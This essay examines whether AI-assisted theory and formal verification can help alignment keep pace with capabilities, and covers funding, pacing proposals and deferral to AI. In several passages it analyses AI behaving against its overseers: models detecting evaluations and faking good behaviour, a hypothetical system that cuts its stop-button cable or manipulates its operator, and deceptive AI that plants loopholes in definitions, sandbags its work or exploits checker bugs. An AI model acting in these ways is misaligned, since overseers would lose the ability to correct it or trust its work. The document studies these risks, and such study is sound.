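AI companies can use the same systems to make AI more capable, so theorists have to speed up enough to compensate. Suppose that without help from AI, dangerous systems would arrive in 10 years and the theory needed to make them safe would take 20. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic is currently about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If that applied to the whole field, the 10 years would become about six. The theory would take about eight years if work on it went 2.4 times as fast, which is too late, but just over four if it went 4.7 times as fast.

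In this example, theory must speed up at least twice as much as capabilities. If AI later made capabilities research five times faster, theory would have to become ten times faster. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Capabilities research does have one handicap, which is that it needs a great deal of computing for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much this matters. AI progress comes from more computing and from better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. To double overall progress, algorithms would therefore have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model says that

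rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra concludes that doubling overall progress might require AI to multiply researchers' labour by about ten, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

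Most alignment theory needs few large experiments, so a tenfold gain in labour could speed it up far more than twofold. This is probably the best argument for Kumar's third premise, but it assumes that AI would help theorists as much as it helps Anthropic's researchers. Much of that help is coding and running experiments, so a theorist who spends most of the day thinking about what a goal is would gain much less.

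Capabilities researchers also get clearer feedback. Lermen points out that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Tests of alignment are harder to trust because a model can fake good behaviour if it knows it is being tested, whereas it can fake a high score on a test of ability only by cheating.

This is already a practical problem. In about 1% of transcripts from its evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognized the test. When researchers suppressed that internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

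Mistakes are also easier to recover from in capabilities research. If a new training method fails, the company loses some money and returns to the old one. If alignment fails in a system much more capable than people, the system might prevent people from retraining it or shutting it down. Lermen calls this an unrecoverable alignment failure. Theorists therefore can't rely on testing their ideas on the most dangerous systems to find their most serious mistakes.

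### Whether safety needs theory more

That last disadvantage is also the main reason to think that easier theoretical research would favour safety. Capabilities researchers can try many things and keep whatever works without knowing why. Someone who must get a very capable system right the first time has much more use for a theory that predicts how the system will behave.

The history of deep learning fits this argument. In the discussion of Kumar's post, a commenter observed that theory had contributed little to the field's progress over about twenty years. One exception is muP, a mathematical method for choosing training settings on a small network that will also work on a large one. If capabilities researchers have done so well with so little theory, making theory easier to produce might not help them much.

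Theory might help AI companies more in future. They may have neglected it because it was slow and expensive, and cheap AI theorists would remove that reason. Kumar mentioned that a full understanding of how networks learn might lead to better training algorithms.

ARC's estimator is an example of theory that could advance both alignment and capabilities. The mathematics for estimating the chance of a catastrophe could also be used to estimate how often a network gives a wrong answer. If the calculation took less compute than running the network on many examples, a company could use it to train more capable models for less money.

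The benefits wouldn't be equal, because the more a piece of theory concerns rare disasters, the less an AI company needs it to make better products. A company can find out whether its model answers 80% or 82% of questions correctly by asking it 10,000 questions. Sampling works badly only for very rare failures, the kind ARC designed its method for.

Other kinds of theory are harder to classify. A proof that software is secure would mostly help defenders, but AI models trained on such proofs could also become more capable. The theory of natural latents might help people find an AI's concept of harm, and perhaps help engineers build systems that learn concepts more efficiently.

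Theory probably helps safety more than capabilities, because capabilities researchers usually have an easier way to find out what works. But Kumar's conclusion also requires safety theory to advance quickly enough to overcome its late start, and that depends on how fast people can find the right concepts.

### What a 60- to 90-day wait would change

Companies or governments could give theorists more time by slowing capabilities down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

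*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a legal waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finished a much more capable model, nobody could use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version.

The delay would be much shorter than a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) projects that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a similar model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers could keep using the previous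 AI model, which is only slightly worse.

In two extra months, a theory programme going 2.4 times faster would do about five months' worth of unautomated research, and one going 4.7 times faster would do about nine. That could be enough to finish a difficult proof or test a promising definition, but it would make little difference to a programme that needs another 20 years. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

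A wait before using a new model for capabilities research could also give safety research a head start. Anthropic's pledge, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Alignment researchers could use the new model during the wait if the company gave them access. If a much better model came out every four months, a 60-day wait would give them a better model than capabilities researchers had about half the time.

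The head start would usually be modest for the same reason the delay is. If the old model is only slightly worse, theorists gain little from the new one. Mathematics may sometimes be an exception, because a slightly better model can prove theorems that the previous one couldn't. OpenAI's model was solving long-standing problems within weeks of starting training, so 60 days could be plenty of time for a theorist with a precise conjecture, but would help one still looking for the right definition much less.

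## When AI help defers the hard problem

A theorist short of time could ask an AI to choose the definition as well as prove the theorem. This might save far more time than having it only write the proof, but people would then have to trust the AI's choice of definition.

People can safely hand over a proof if they understand the statement and can trust the checker. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze could still rely on the result because he knew what the theorem meant.

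Letting an AI choose the concepts or write the specification is much riskier. Even if every proof that follows is correct, this defers the hard problem, because Lean can't check whether the AI chose well and safety therefore depends on the AI's judgement.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying they fixed the bug one hour after it was reported. The bug would have let someone prove any statement, so nobody had to debate whether it was a bug. A bad definition is harder to notice because it causes no contradiction.

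### A checked theorem that a system is corrigible

An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people in charge correct it, retrain it and shut it down. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) makes corrigibility a central requirement for any AI that takes over safety work.

Suppose a company asks an AI to prove that a new system, *S*, is corrigible. The AI writes a definition in Lean, formal descriptions of *S* and its surroundings, and a proof that Lean accepts. In words, the definition is:

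whenever the stop signal reaches *S*, *S* halts within one second.

*S* could satisfy this definition by cutting the cable to the stop button. The signal would then never arrive, so *S* would qualify automatically, just as zero did in the faulty twin-prime theorem.

The company notices the problem, so the AI changes the definition to require that *S* halt whenever an operator presses the button. But *S* could still talk the operator out of pressing it. The AI then adds that *S* must never make the operator less likely to press the button. This rules out manipulation, but it also stops *S* from truthfully telling the operator that a fire alarm was false. The definition has to allow honest reassurance and forbid manipulation, and researchers don't agree on how to tell them apart.

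After several more rounds, the AI delivers 3,000 lines of definitions that cover manipulation, copies of *S* on other machines and much else. The company's engineers can't think of another bad system that would pass, and Lean accepts the new proof. The company now has this support for its claims:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The theorem follows from the definitions and axioms | The proof checker |
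| The definition excludes every system that people would consider incorrigible | The AI's judgement and the engineers' failure to find an exception |
| The formal description of *S* matches the trained network | The AI's judgement and any tests people have run |
| The description of the surroundings includes every way *S* could interfere | The AI's judgement and the engineers' knowledge of their own equipment |
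| The AI's written explanation matches the formal proof | The AI's word, unless someone has compared them |

Lean has verified only the claim in the top row. If the definition leaves out some kind of manipulation, *S* could use it and the theorem would still be true.

A written explanation can also be wrong when the formal proof is right. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorizes the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When ChatGPT was asked to put this argument into Lean, it instead produced a correct proof with the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it.

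Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest version in Lean needs five, which makes it weaker. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

This is a minor problem for a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. It would matter more to the company, which would probably use the AI's written explanation to decide whether 3,000 lines of definitions made sense.

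### Judging the research and judging the researcher

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) examines how people could evaluate alignment research by AI systems about as good at it as top human experts. People can judge the research itself or the process that produced it. For example, a physicist might check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while a layperson would look at the authors' reputations and the peer review.

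Most people combine the two methods. A detective might believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

Suppose the AI is honest but mistaken. People can catch its mistakes by reading its research if they understand the subject and don't share the AI's misconceptions. But Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they split the work into small tasks and listened to AIs debate the theory. Training that rewards convincing research can also make an honest AI's mistakes harder to find.

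Researchers can instead judge the process by testing how well the AI's abilities carry over to harder problems. They might train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it at difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't check its answers. But it is unclear what the easier problems would be for definitions of corrigibility, and success at proving theorems is only weak evidence that an AI is good at choosing definitions.

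A deceptive AI could defeat both methods. A reviewer who catches most accidental bugs in a program may miss one that a colleague has hidden, and an AI could design a loophole in a definition to stay hidden long after the review. It could also hold back its best ideas. Reviewers would find no errors in the work it submitted, but they wouldn't know it could have done better. Tests of the process also fail if the AI recognizes them and behaves well only while being tested. Examining its internal activity might help, though Carlsmith warns that some AIs might be able to manipulate that too.

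Proofs avoid most of these problems, because a checker rejects an invalid proof whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about getting experimental and formal work from a deceptive AI than conceptual work, although he finds the whole idea scary.

Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, such as attempts to formalize agency. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside this definition because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy show.

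He still wants to automate conceptual research eventually, but he plans to automate experimental research first and use it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people notice them.

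Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances first. Anthropic's two studies support the first step of the plan, because AI agents did most of the experimental work once people had chosen the measures. There is much less evidence that such experiments would teach people to recognize a good definition.

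### Research that looks right and isn't

The worry about honest mistakes predates today's AI researchers. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) describes a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them. Wentworth thinks a client this ignorant is at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems, as an expert who objects.

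A company that outsources alignment would be in the client's position. It wouldn't know what to ask for, and it might not notice that it had received the wrong thing, so it couldn't improve by trial and error. In the corrigibility example, engineers who had never thought about copies of *S* on other machines wouldn't have asked the AI to account for those copies. Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to hand alignment over to AI to become more expert in it themselves.

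In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski describes a milder form of the problem from his own research. When he asked AI models for new proofs, they often produced a plausible one that assumed the conclusion in one of its steps. The flaws took him longer to find as the models improved, so he feared that AI was becoming more convincing faster than it was becoming more accurate. He calls such output "slop".

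Demski quotes a scenario by Wentworth in which an AI company's alignment team asks an early transformative AI how to align superintelligence. The team receives a plausible but wrong answer, believes the problem is solved and builds a much stronger system. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late to fix it.

A commenter objected that an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well. Its ideas for making AI more capable should then be as bad as its ideas for making AI safe, and the company would never reach superintelligence. Demski replied that companies can quickly test whether changes make an AI more capable and discard those that don't, but they would keep changes that seem to work and cause trouble months or years later. This reply is convincing because it requires only that long-term effects are harder to test than immediate ones.

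The commenter also thought it hardly mattered whether the AI gave a convincing wrong answer or admitted that it didn't know. Either way, alignment would remain unsolved and someone would still build superintelligence. Demski thought an admission would be much better, but agreed that this depends on whether companies would listen, which would mean being prepared to stop.

Faulty proofs are now a smaller problem. Demski suggested asking for proofs that a computer could check, and current models can often supply them. An AI can still write a convincing but wrong definition of corrigibility, though, and a proof checker won't catch the error.

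A reviewer of Wentworth's essay gave the more basic reply that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If it weren't, someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The reviewer still worried that people can't test an AI's advice on the real task, and that a reckless company might follow its AI's reckless plans.

Checking is probably easier, but it can still be hard. Two other researchers took about 20 hours to find the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's first proof about natural latents, and that was a mathematical argument by people who wanted to get it right. A subtle mistake in a definition of manipulation could take much longer to find.

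### Why Christiano would prepare now

Better AI might eventually do this conceptual work well. When he returned to ARC, Christiano gave several reasons to prepare anyway. He expects that if existing alignment methods break down, people will have months or years to find an alternative, but probably not decades. He thinks building uncontrollable AI probably won't be delayed by even four years.

He expects human attention to be very scarce then because people will be busy with immediate threats. This would make it hard to start an ambitious project unless someone had already worked out how to run it. For example, a team could put thousands of AI agents to work at once if it already had a tested procedure for judging definitions. Otherwise, it would first have to develop one in the middle of a crisis.

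Christiano also thinks AI may remain weak at conceptual research and strategy after it has sped up most other work. Its research could be slop that performs well only in the short term. People would then have to make more of the difficult decisions themselves, when they would already have too little time.

Even very capable AI would have trouble meeting the short deadline. Thousands of agents can search for different proofs at once, but some work has to happen in order. Researchers may need to try a definition and see how it fails before finding a better one. People would also need time to understand an unfamiliar solution before they could trust it.

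Christiano doubts one argument for waiting, that future AI will be too different for today's theory to apply. He thinks his 2016 account of the likely form of transformative AI describes the systems of 2026 well, and he expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI.

However, a year of preparation might not be worth much if AI could do the same work in a few days. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people, which would let them do a year's work in about 12 days or less. But this assumes that they are good at conceptual work and don't have to wait for people to check it, and Christiano doubts both. His argument is strongest for work that would help people judge what AI produces, because that work saves human time when human time is scarcest.

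### The case for deferring

Supporters of deferral can argue that people will check the definitions, that AI systems will check each other, and that each AI only has to be good enough to align the next one. This argument doesn't assume that people will accept whatever an AI tells them.

Definitions are usually much shorter than proofs. In the Signal project, the specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust are only 0.4% as long as the proofs, so the people who understand the goal can concentrate on whether the specification expresses it.

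In other projects, checking the definitions can still be a lot of work. For the classification of finite simple groups, Xena reports that the file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Someone who could pick out the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that matter and check 50 an hour would need 112 hours.

Short definitions can also be wrong. The first definition of corrigibility was one line long, and a reader could understand every word without thinking of the cable. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI does the formalizing. This is good advice for mathematicians, who know what the theorem is supposed to mean, but a safety researcher reading a definition of manipulation may not know exactly what it should include.

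AI could search for the worst system that satisfies a definition, as it could for a sorting program. It would probably find the cable-cutting system immediately. But people might disagree about a system that keeps its operators calm by choosing which true facts to mention, just as agent theorists disagree about logical counterfactuals.

If one AI misses a mistake, another might catch it. Suppose five AI reviewers each overlook one faulty definition in five. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overlook the same fault is

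0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%.

But suppose 5% of the faults exploit a misconception that all five reviewers learned from similar training data. Then all five will miss at least 5% of the faults, over 150 times as many. Adding more reviewers with the same misconception wouldn't help.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger in safety assessments. Ten AI-written papers might each conclude that a new model isn't scheming, which would be strong evidence if they were independent. But if all ten relied on the same theory of how models behave, one mistake in the theory could invalidate them all. Human researchers share assumptions too, but AI researchers may have the same weights and training, and they can produce far more papers for people to combine.

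The independent checker nanoda did not have Lean's kernel bug, according to a release note from Lean (2026), so it would normally have exposed a false proof that exploited the bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both Lean's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore protect much better against accidents than against an AI that is trying to fool all of them.

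Formal proofs have to prove the right thing. Artificial Wasteland's Lean files passed six kernels, but the website still overstated what they proved. The natural latents conjecture had a better check, because two people had independently written it in Lean and the proof covered both versions. The same check would be valuable for corrigibility, but two people defining it separately might produce definitions that disagree.

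The most ambitious argument is that the first AI doesn't need to solve alignment completely. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which an AI that is sufficiently aligned, wise and competent makes its successors more aligned, wise and competent. Humans would defer to an AI only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, since weaker systems are less likely to scheme and are easier to oversee. Humans would keep the power to make long-term decisions about values.

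A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the successors really do improve. Suppose the first AI has a 5% chance of building a dangerously misaligned successor. If every later AI has the same chance, the probability of getting through ten handovers safely is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If each AI halves the risk for the next handover, the probability is about 90%. The first handover is equally risky in both cases, so people couldn't tell from its success which case they were in.

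Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. It tentatively estimates that, given a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks successfully, even if their project led its rivals by only about a month. The essay mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming. It recommends rushed deferral only when people can't gain more time, and calls the risks huge.

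In the closest test so far, run by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 closed most of the safety gap in a slightly more capable model. This is encouraging, but people had already chosen the audit that measured the gap. An AI fully in charge of its successor's alignment would have to decide what to measure, and Redwood Research acknowledges that people couldn't effectively check such work.

### Telling progress from deferral

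One test of how much a programme relies on deferral is which of its results would still stand if its AI turned out to have been dishonest. The natural latents theorem would, because people wrote the conjecture and Lean checked the proof. The scores in ARC's contest would too, provided that the entrants' programs hadn't found a new way to cheat. The company's corrigibility theorem would still be true, but nobody would have a good reason to rely on its definition of corrigibility.

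A programme is making progress if its list of untested assumptions is getting shorter. Zellic and V12's work on x86 chips, for example, has begun to remove one limitation of the proofs about 123 software libraries. Proving a hundred theorems about the same unexamined definition of harm brings a programme no closer to establishing whether the definition is right.

Another good sign is that people sometimes reject the AI's definitions for reasons they can explain. Before asking for a definition of corrigibility, researchers could write down twenty imaginary systems and agree which ones should count as corrigible. They should hide some of these from the AI so that it can't write a definition to fit them. If the researchers always change their minds to agree with the AI, they may be learning from it, but they may also have stopped checking its work. The contributor who noticed that GPT-5.6 had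 proved a bound for the wrong kind of latent was still checking.

A programme's schedule can also indicate whether it defers the hard problem. Christiano thinks that if ARC's plan is going to fail, ARC may well find out within a year. Researchers who leave their central definition to a future AI can't find out whether it works until that AI exists, however many theorems they prove in the meantime.

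Some programmes may defer deliberately, and they should be able to show that the AI's judgement is good. Joshua Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research*, argues that a developer should defer to an AI if its process leads to better conclusions than people would otherwise reach. He suggests training an AI only on data up to 2020, then testing whether it makes superhuman forecasts and discovers key results in major fields. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an AI the notes and code from a finished research project and comparing how well it and human researchers continue the work.

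These tests would be much better evidence than a record of proving theorems, because they require the AI to choose what to believe and what to try next. They would be less informative about a deceptive AI, which could do well on old research problems and then write a faulty definition when people were relying on it.

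## What to fund now

Better AI provers could make the search for concepts more worth funding, because a good concept would be less likely to go to waste for lack of a proof. A simple model illustrates how much difference this could make. Its figures are all hypothetical, and it assumes that the four stages of a theory programme succeed or fail independently.

Suppose a programme has a 0.2 chance of finding the right concepts, a 0.4 chance of stating its problem precisely, a 0.2 chance of proving the result and a 0.3 chance of connecting it to a real system. Its chance of success is

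0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0048, or 0.48%.

If AI raises the chance of a proof to 90%, the overall chance of success rises to 2.16%. The table shows how much the overall chance would rise if a funder added ten percentage points to the chance of success at one stage.

| Stage that the funder improves | Gain before AI improved the proofs | Gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 points | 1.08 points |
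| Precise statement | 0.12 points | 0.54 points |
| Proof | 0.24 points | 0.24 points |
| Connection to real systems | 0.16 points | 0.72 points |

Better concepts are now worth 4.5 times as much as better proofs, though the two used to be worth the same. But a ten-point improvement may cost far more at one stage than at another.

AI might also find the concepts without the funder's help. If there is a 50% chance of that, the gain from funding concepts halves to 0.54 points, which is still more than the original 0.24.

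### Assumptions that would reverse the result

Any one of these changes would cut the gain from 0.54 points to 0.24, and anything worse would make concept work less valuable than it was before AI improved:

- The chance that AI would find the concepts anyway is 78% instead of 50%.
- AI raises the chance of a proof to only 0.4 instead of 0.9.
- The money adds 4.4 points to the chance of finding the concepts instead of ten.
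- The extra concepts have a 13% chance of connecting to real systems instead of 30%.

Smaller shortfalls can together reduce the gain. If AI raised the chance of a proof to 0.6 and the money added only six points, the gain would be about 0.22.

Each of these changes is plausible. In October OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, so a 0.9 chance of proving one particular theorem is a guess about future provers. Faster AI progress leaves people less time to find concepts, so ten points could easily shrink to four. Concepts that take extra money to find may be more abstract and harder to apply to a neural network.

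The chance that AI finds the concepts anyway is the hardest figure to estimate. According to a comment on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, fairly ordinary improvements in AI also make models more helpful with conceptual alignment research. If so, the chance rises with every new model.

However, people would still have to recognize the right concept among the AI's suggestions. Once they had it, the remaining stages would have a 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 10.8% chance of success. If there is a 50% chance that AI suggests the right concept, making people ten points more likely to pick it adds

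0.5 × 0.1 × 10.8% = 0.54 points.

The same improvement in finding concepts is worth exactly as much in the 50% case. A researcher who has spent years on definitions of deception might be useful either way, by finding a good definition or by recognizing one that an AI proposes.

### Nesov's case for unfinished agendas

Vladimir_Nesov gives another reason to fund theory, even if people have no hope of finishing it before transformative AI arrives. The first AIs that do research will need to be told what to work on. People can put even a hopelessly incomplete agenda into a prompt, but if nobody has written one, they will have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what matters. The better people understand an agenda, the better they can direct the AI and decide whether the work is worth doing.

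The argument doesn't depend on transformative AI being far away. It applies most to agent theory, because other alignment work, such as research on controlling current models, could be useful soon even if no research is handed over to AIs.

Natural latents are a small example of what Vladimir_Nesov had in mind. AI helped prove a conjecture that Wentworth and Lorell had been unable to prove themselves. But they left the AI a precise statement, which is much more than most unfinished agendas contain. Nobody has shown that an AI can do the same for something as vague as logical counterfactuals.

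Charbel-Raphaël replied that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI than nothing, but that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. In the model, a tenfold discount would cut the gain of 1.08 points to about 0.11, less than half the original value of concept work. The model's conclusion therefore doesn't hold if the discount is right.

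One of his reasons is that if only months or a few years remain, time spent on deep theory takes time away from testing existing AI models or working on government policy. The model doesn't measure this tradeoff because it only compares theoretical work with other theoretical work. A funder would need a separate estimate of what the other work achieves.

He also worried that current agendas might be misguided, in which case handing them to AI would entrench bad ideas. For example, thousands of agents might refine a mistaken definition of deception because a hundred papers had been written about it. He suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods or verification. Funders could reduce this danger by paying researchers to write down the objections to their own ideas and the approaches that failed. In ARC's contest, 504aldo's list of 25 failed ideas helped other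 entrants.

Theorists have an obvious motive to believe that their work will stay relevant, which is a good reason to test that claim. A funder could give the same open problem to two groups of AI agents, one with the human researchers' notes and one without, and ask experts to compare the results without knowing which group produced which.

In Anthropic's experiments, varied starting directions helped its agents, but human researchers' ideas did not. Good directions may matter more in theoretical work, where finding out that an idea is bad can take months instead of half an hour.

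Another commenter, Davidmanheim, defended long-term work on different grounds. Even if AI soon matches people at most tasks, superintelligence might take much longer. People who plan only for the outcome they think most likely will undervalue research that would be useful in other outcomes.

### What a handover to AI would change

Nikola Jurkovic accepted the idea of preparing research for AI to finish, but pointed out that the research is wasted if AI agents never take it up. He expected the leaders of AI companies, or agents they trust, to choose which agendas to pursue. An agenda that only its author understands would probably get no AI labour, however good it is. He therefore wanted researchers to put more effort now into credibility and into a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk.

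He also advised researchers to prepare to supervise AI agents. For a time, agents may be very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it, and companies may want human experts to direct large numbers of them. Someone without recognized credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get such a job.

Finally, he recommended postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap. This can conflict with the advice about credibility, because working software is often the easiest way to impress a company.

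A further reply concluded that if AI help is coming soon, the most valuable things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and early evidence about whether it can work. Both are reasons to do the hard part first, which is also one sign that a programme isn't merely deferring its problem.

### Whether outsiders will have the models and computing

Wentworth disagreed with Jurkovic about company leaders. He expected at least one leading company to keep selling access to nearly its best models, so outsiders could use them for any research agenda. Researchers should therefore learn to use AI well instead of trying to persuade executives.

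Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies control most of the computing power. Once AI can do research, he expected them to use more of it on their own projects and sell less, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Safety research also has to keep pace with capabilities, so speeding it up isn't enough if dangerous AI still arrives first.

Wentworth found this unconvincing because building models and using them are different skills, so it makes economic sense for some companies to sell access. He also doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power at all.

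Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models, either because a model is too useful for cyberattacks or because a company could earn more by using it privately. Companies might also sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerated, a 90-day delay could put outsiders as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Ruthenis proposed that a trusted organization arrange early access and share it among alignment researchers.

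Events since then support both sides. Lorell, working outside any AI company, proved the natural latents theorem with help from AI models, and 504aldo competed in ARC's contest alone with Claude. The computing for an average October result cost perhaps $100 to $1,000. At that price, $50,000 would pay for 50 to 500 attempts at a theorem. Wentworth seems to have been right that much theoretical work doesn't need a company's computing budget.

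OpenAI had not released the model that produced the October results, so a theorist with a precise conjecture could not buy time on it. For provers, access to the best model may matter more than having a lot of computing power.

Some outside researchers can get help through special programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide AI tools and computing to researchers supported by a new mathematics initiative, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI is giving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a secure place to work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their job is to evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards, so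 this doesn't help a theorist who wants to run a thousand proof attempts.

### What funders are already paying for

In May 2026 Kumar put total investment in several organizations working on formal methods, specifications and related tools at about $105–145 million. The figure came from an AI model, but its largest part is easy to check. Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple founded, accounts for $79 million, which matches its £59 million budget at an exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound.

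Kumar's estimate is a poor measure of what the world spends on alignment theory. It leaves out ARC and most agent theory. It also counts ARIA's whole multi-year budget, although ARIA has since moved much of the programme to cybersecurity. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million for its first phase, which alone could match Kumar's total.

Kumar compared this sum with an expected $37–100 billion a year in philanthropy. The lower figure matches an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. The Next Web reports that she valued the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes combined, not only AI safety.

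Much of that wealth is in AI companies' shares, so it could shrink before anyone gives it away. Something similar happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, greatly increased the money available for AI safety and people left their jobs to start new organizations. The exchange collapsed within months, and the money disappeared. Even funders who expect a large increase in donations should avoid promising researchers salaries that depend on it.

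The largest recent government effort is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science. The average is about £450,000 per project.

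One grant went to LawZero, the nonprofit developing the Scientist AI. The work includes contextualization, the step that separates facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues had no finished algorithm for this step. The grant is a good example of funding a part of a theory programme that better provers can't supply.

AISI had promised another round for the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Private funders could fill the gap quickly by starting from AISI's reviews of 41 shortlisted proposals that it didn't fund. Funding all 41 at the average grant size would cost about £18 million, but some may not deserve funding.

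ARIA also makes smaller grants outside Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 each. One supports Dovetail Research and Alfred Harwood, who helped find the flaw in the first proof about natural latents. Another supports an attempt to formalize ARC's old problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.

Philanthropists have offered larger sums for neighbouring work:

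- Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for research on risks from frontier AI, with grants of up to $1 million or of $1–5 million and more, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* gives one aim as explaining why models still learn goals that fail in new situations. The call closed in May.
- Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* offered $100,000 to $1 million per project in 2026 for AI tools and research in mathematics. It also offers seed grants of up to $100,000 for datasets, benchmarks and early tools.
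- The OpenAI Foundation announced about $1 billion of giving for 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's co-founders will lead its work on "AI resilience", alongside a separate programme for health and life sciences.

In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy set aside roughly $40 million in 2025 for technical safety work over five months, and was willing to spend much more if the applications were good enough. Kumar likewise thought talent and capable institutions were scarcer than money, so finding people to fund may be a funder's hardest task.

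### Comparing the options

Conceptual researchers look like the best choice for most of the extra money, if the funder can identify good ones. Africa argues that when research is easier to carry out, senior researchers with good judgement become more valuable because each can direct more work. The strongest reason comes from the model, in which better concepts bring the largest gain for each ten points of improvement. Mathematicians who can turn a vague concern into a precise question also qualify, even if they have never worked on AI.

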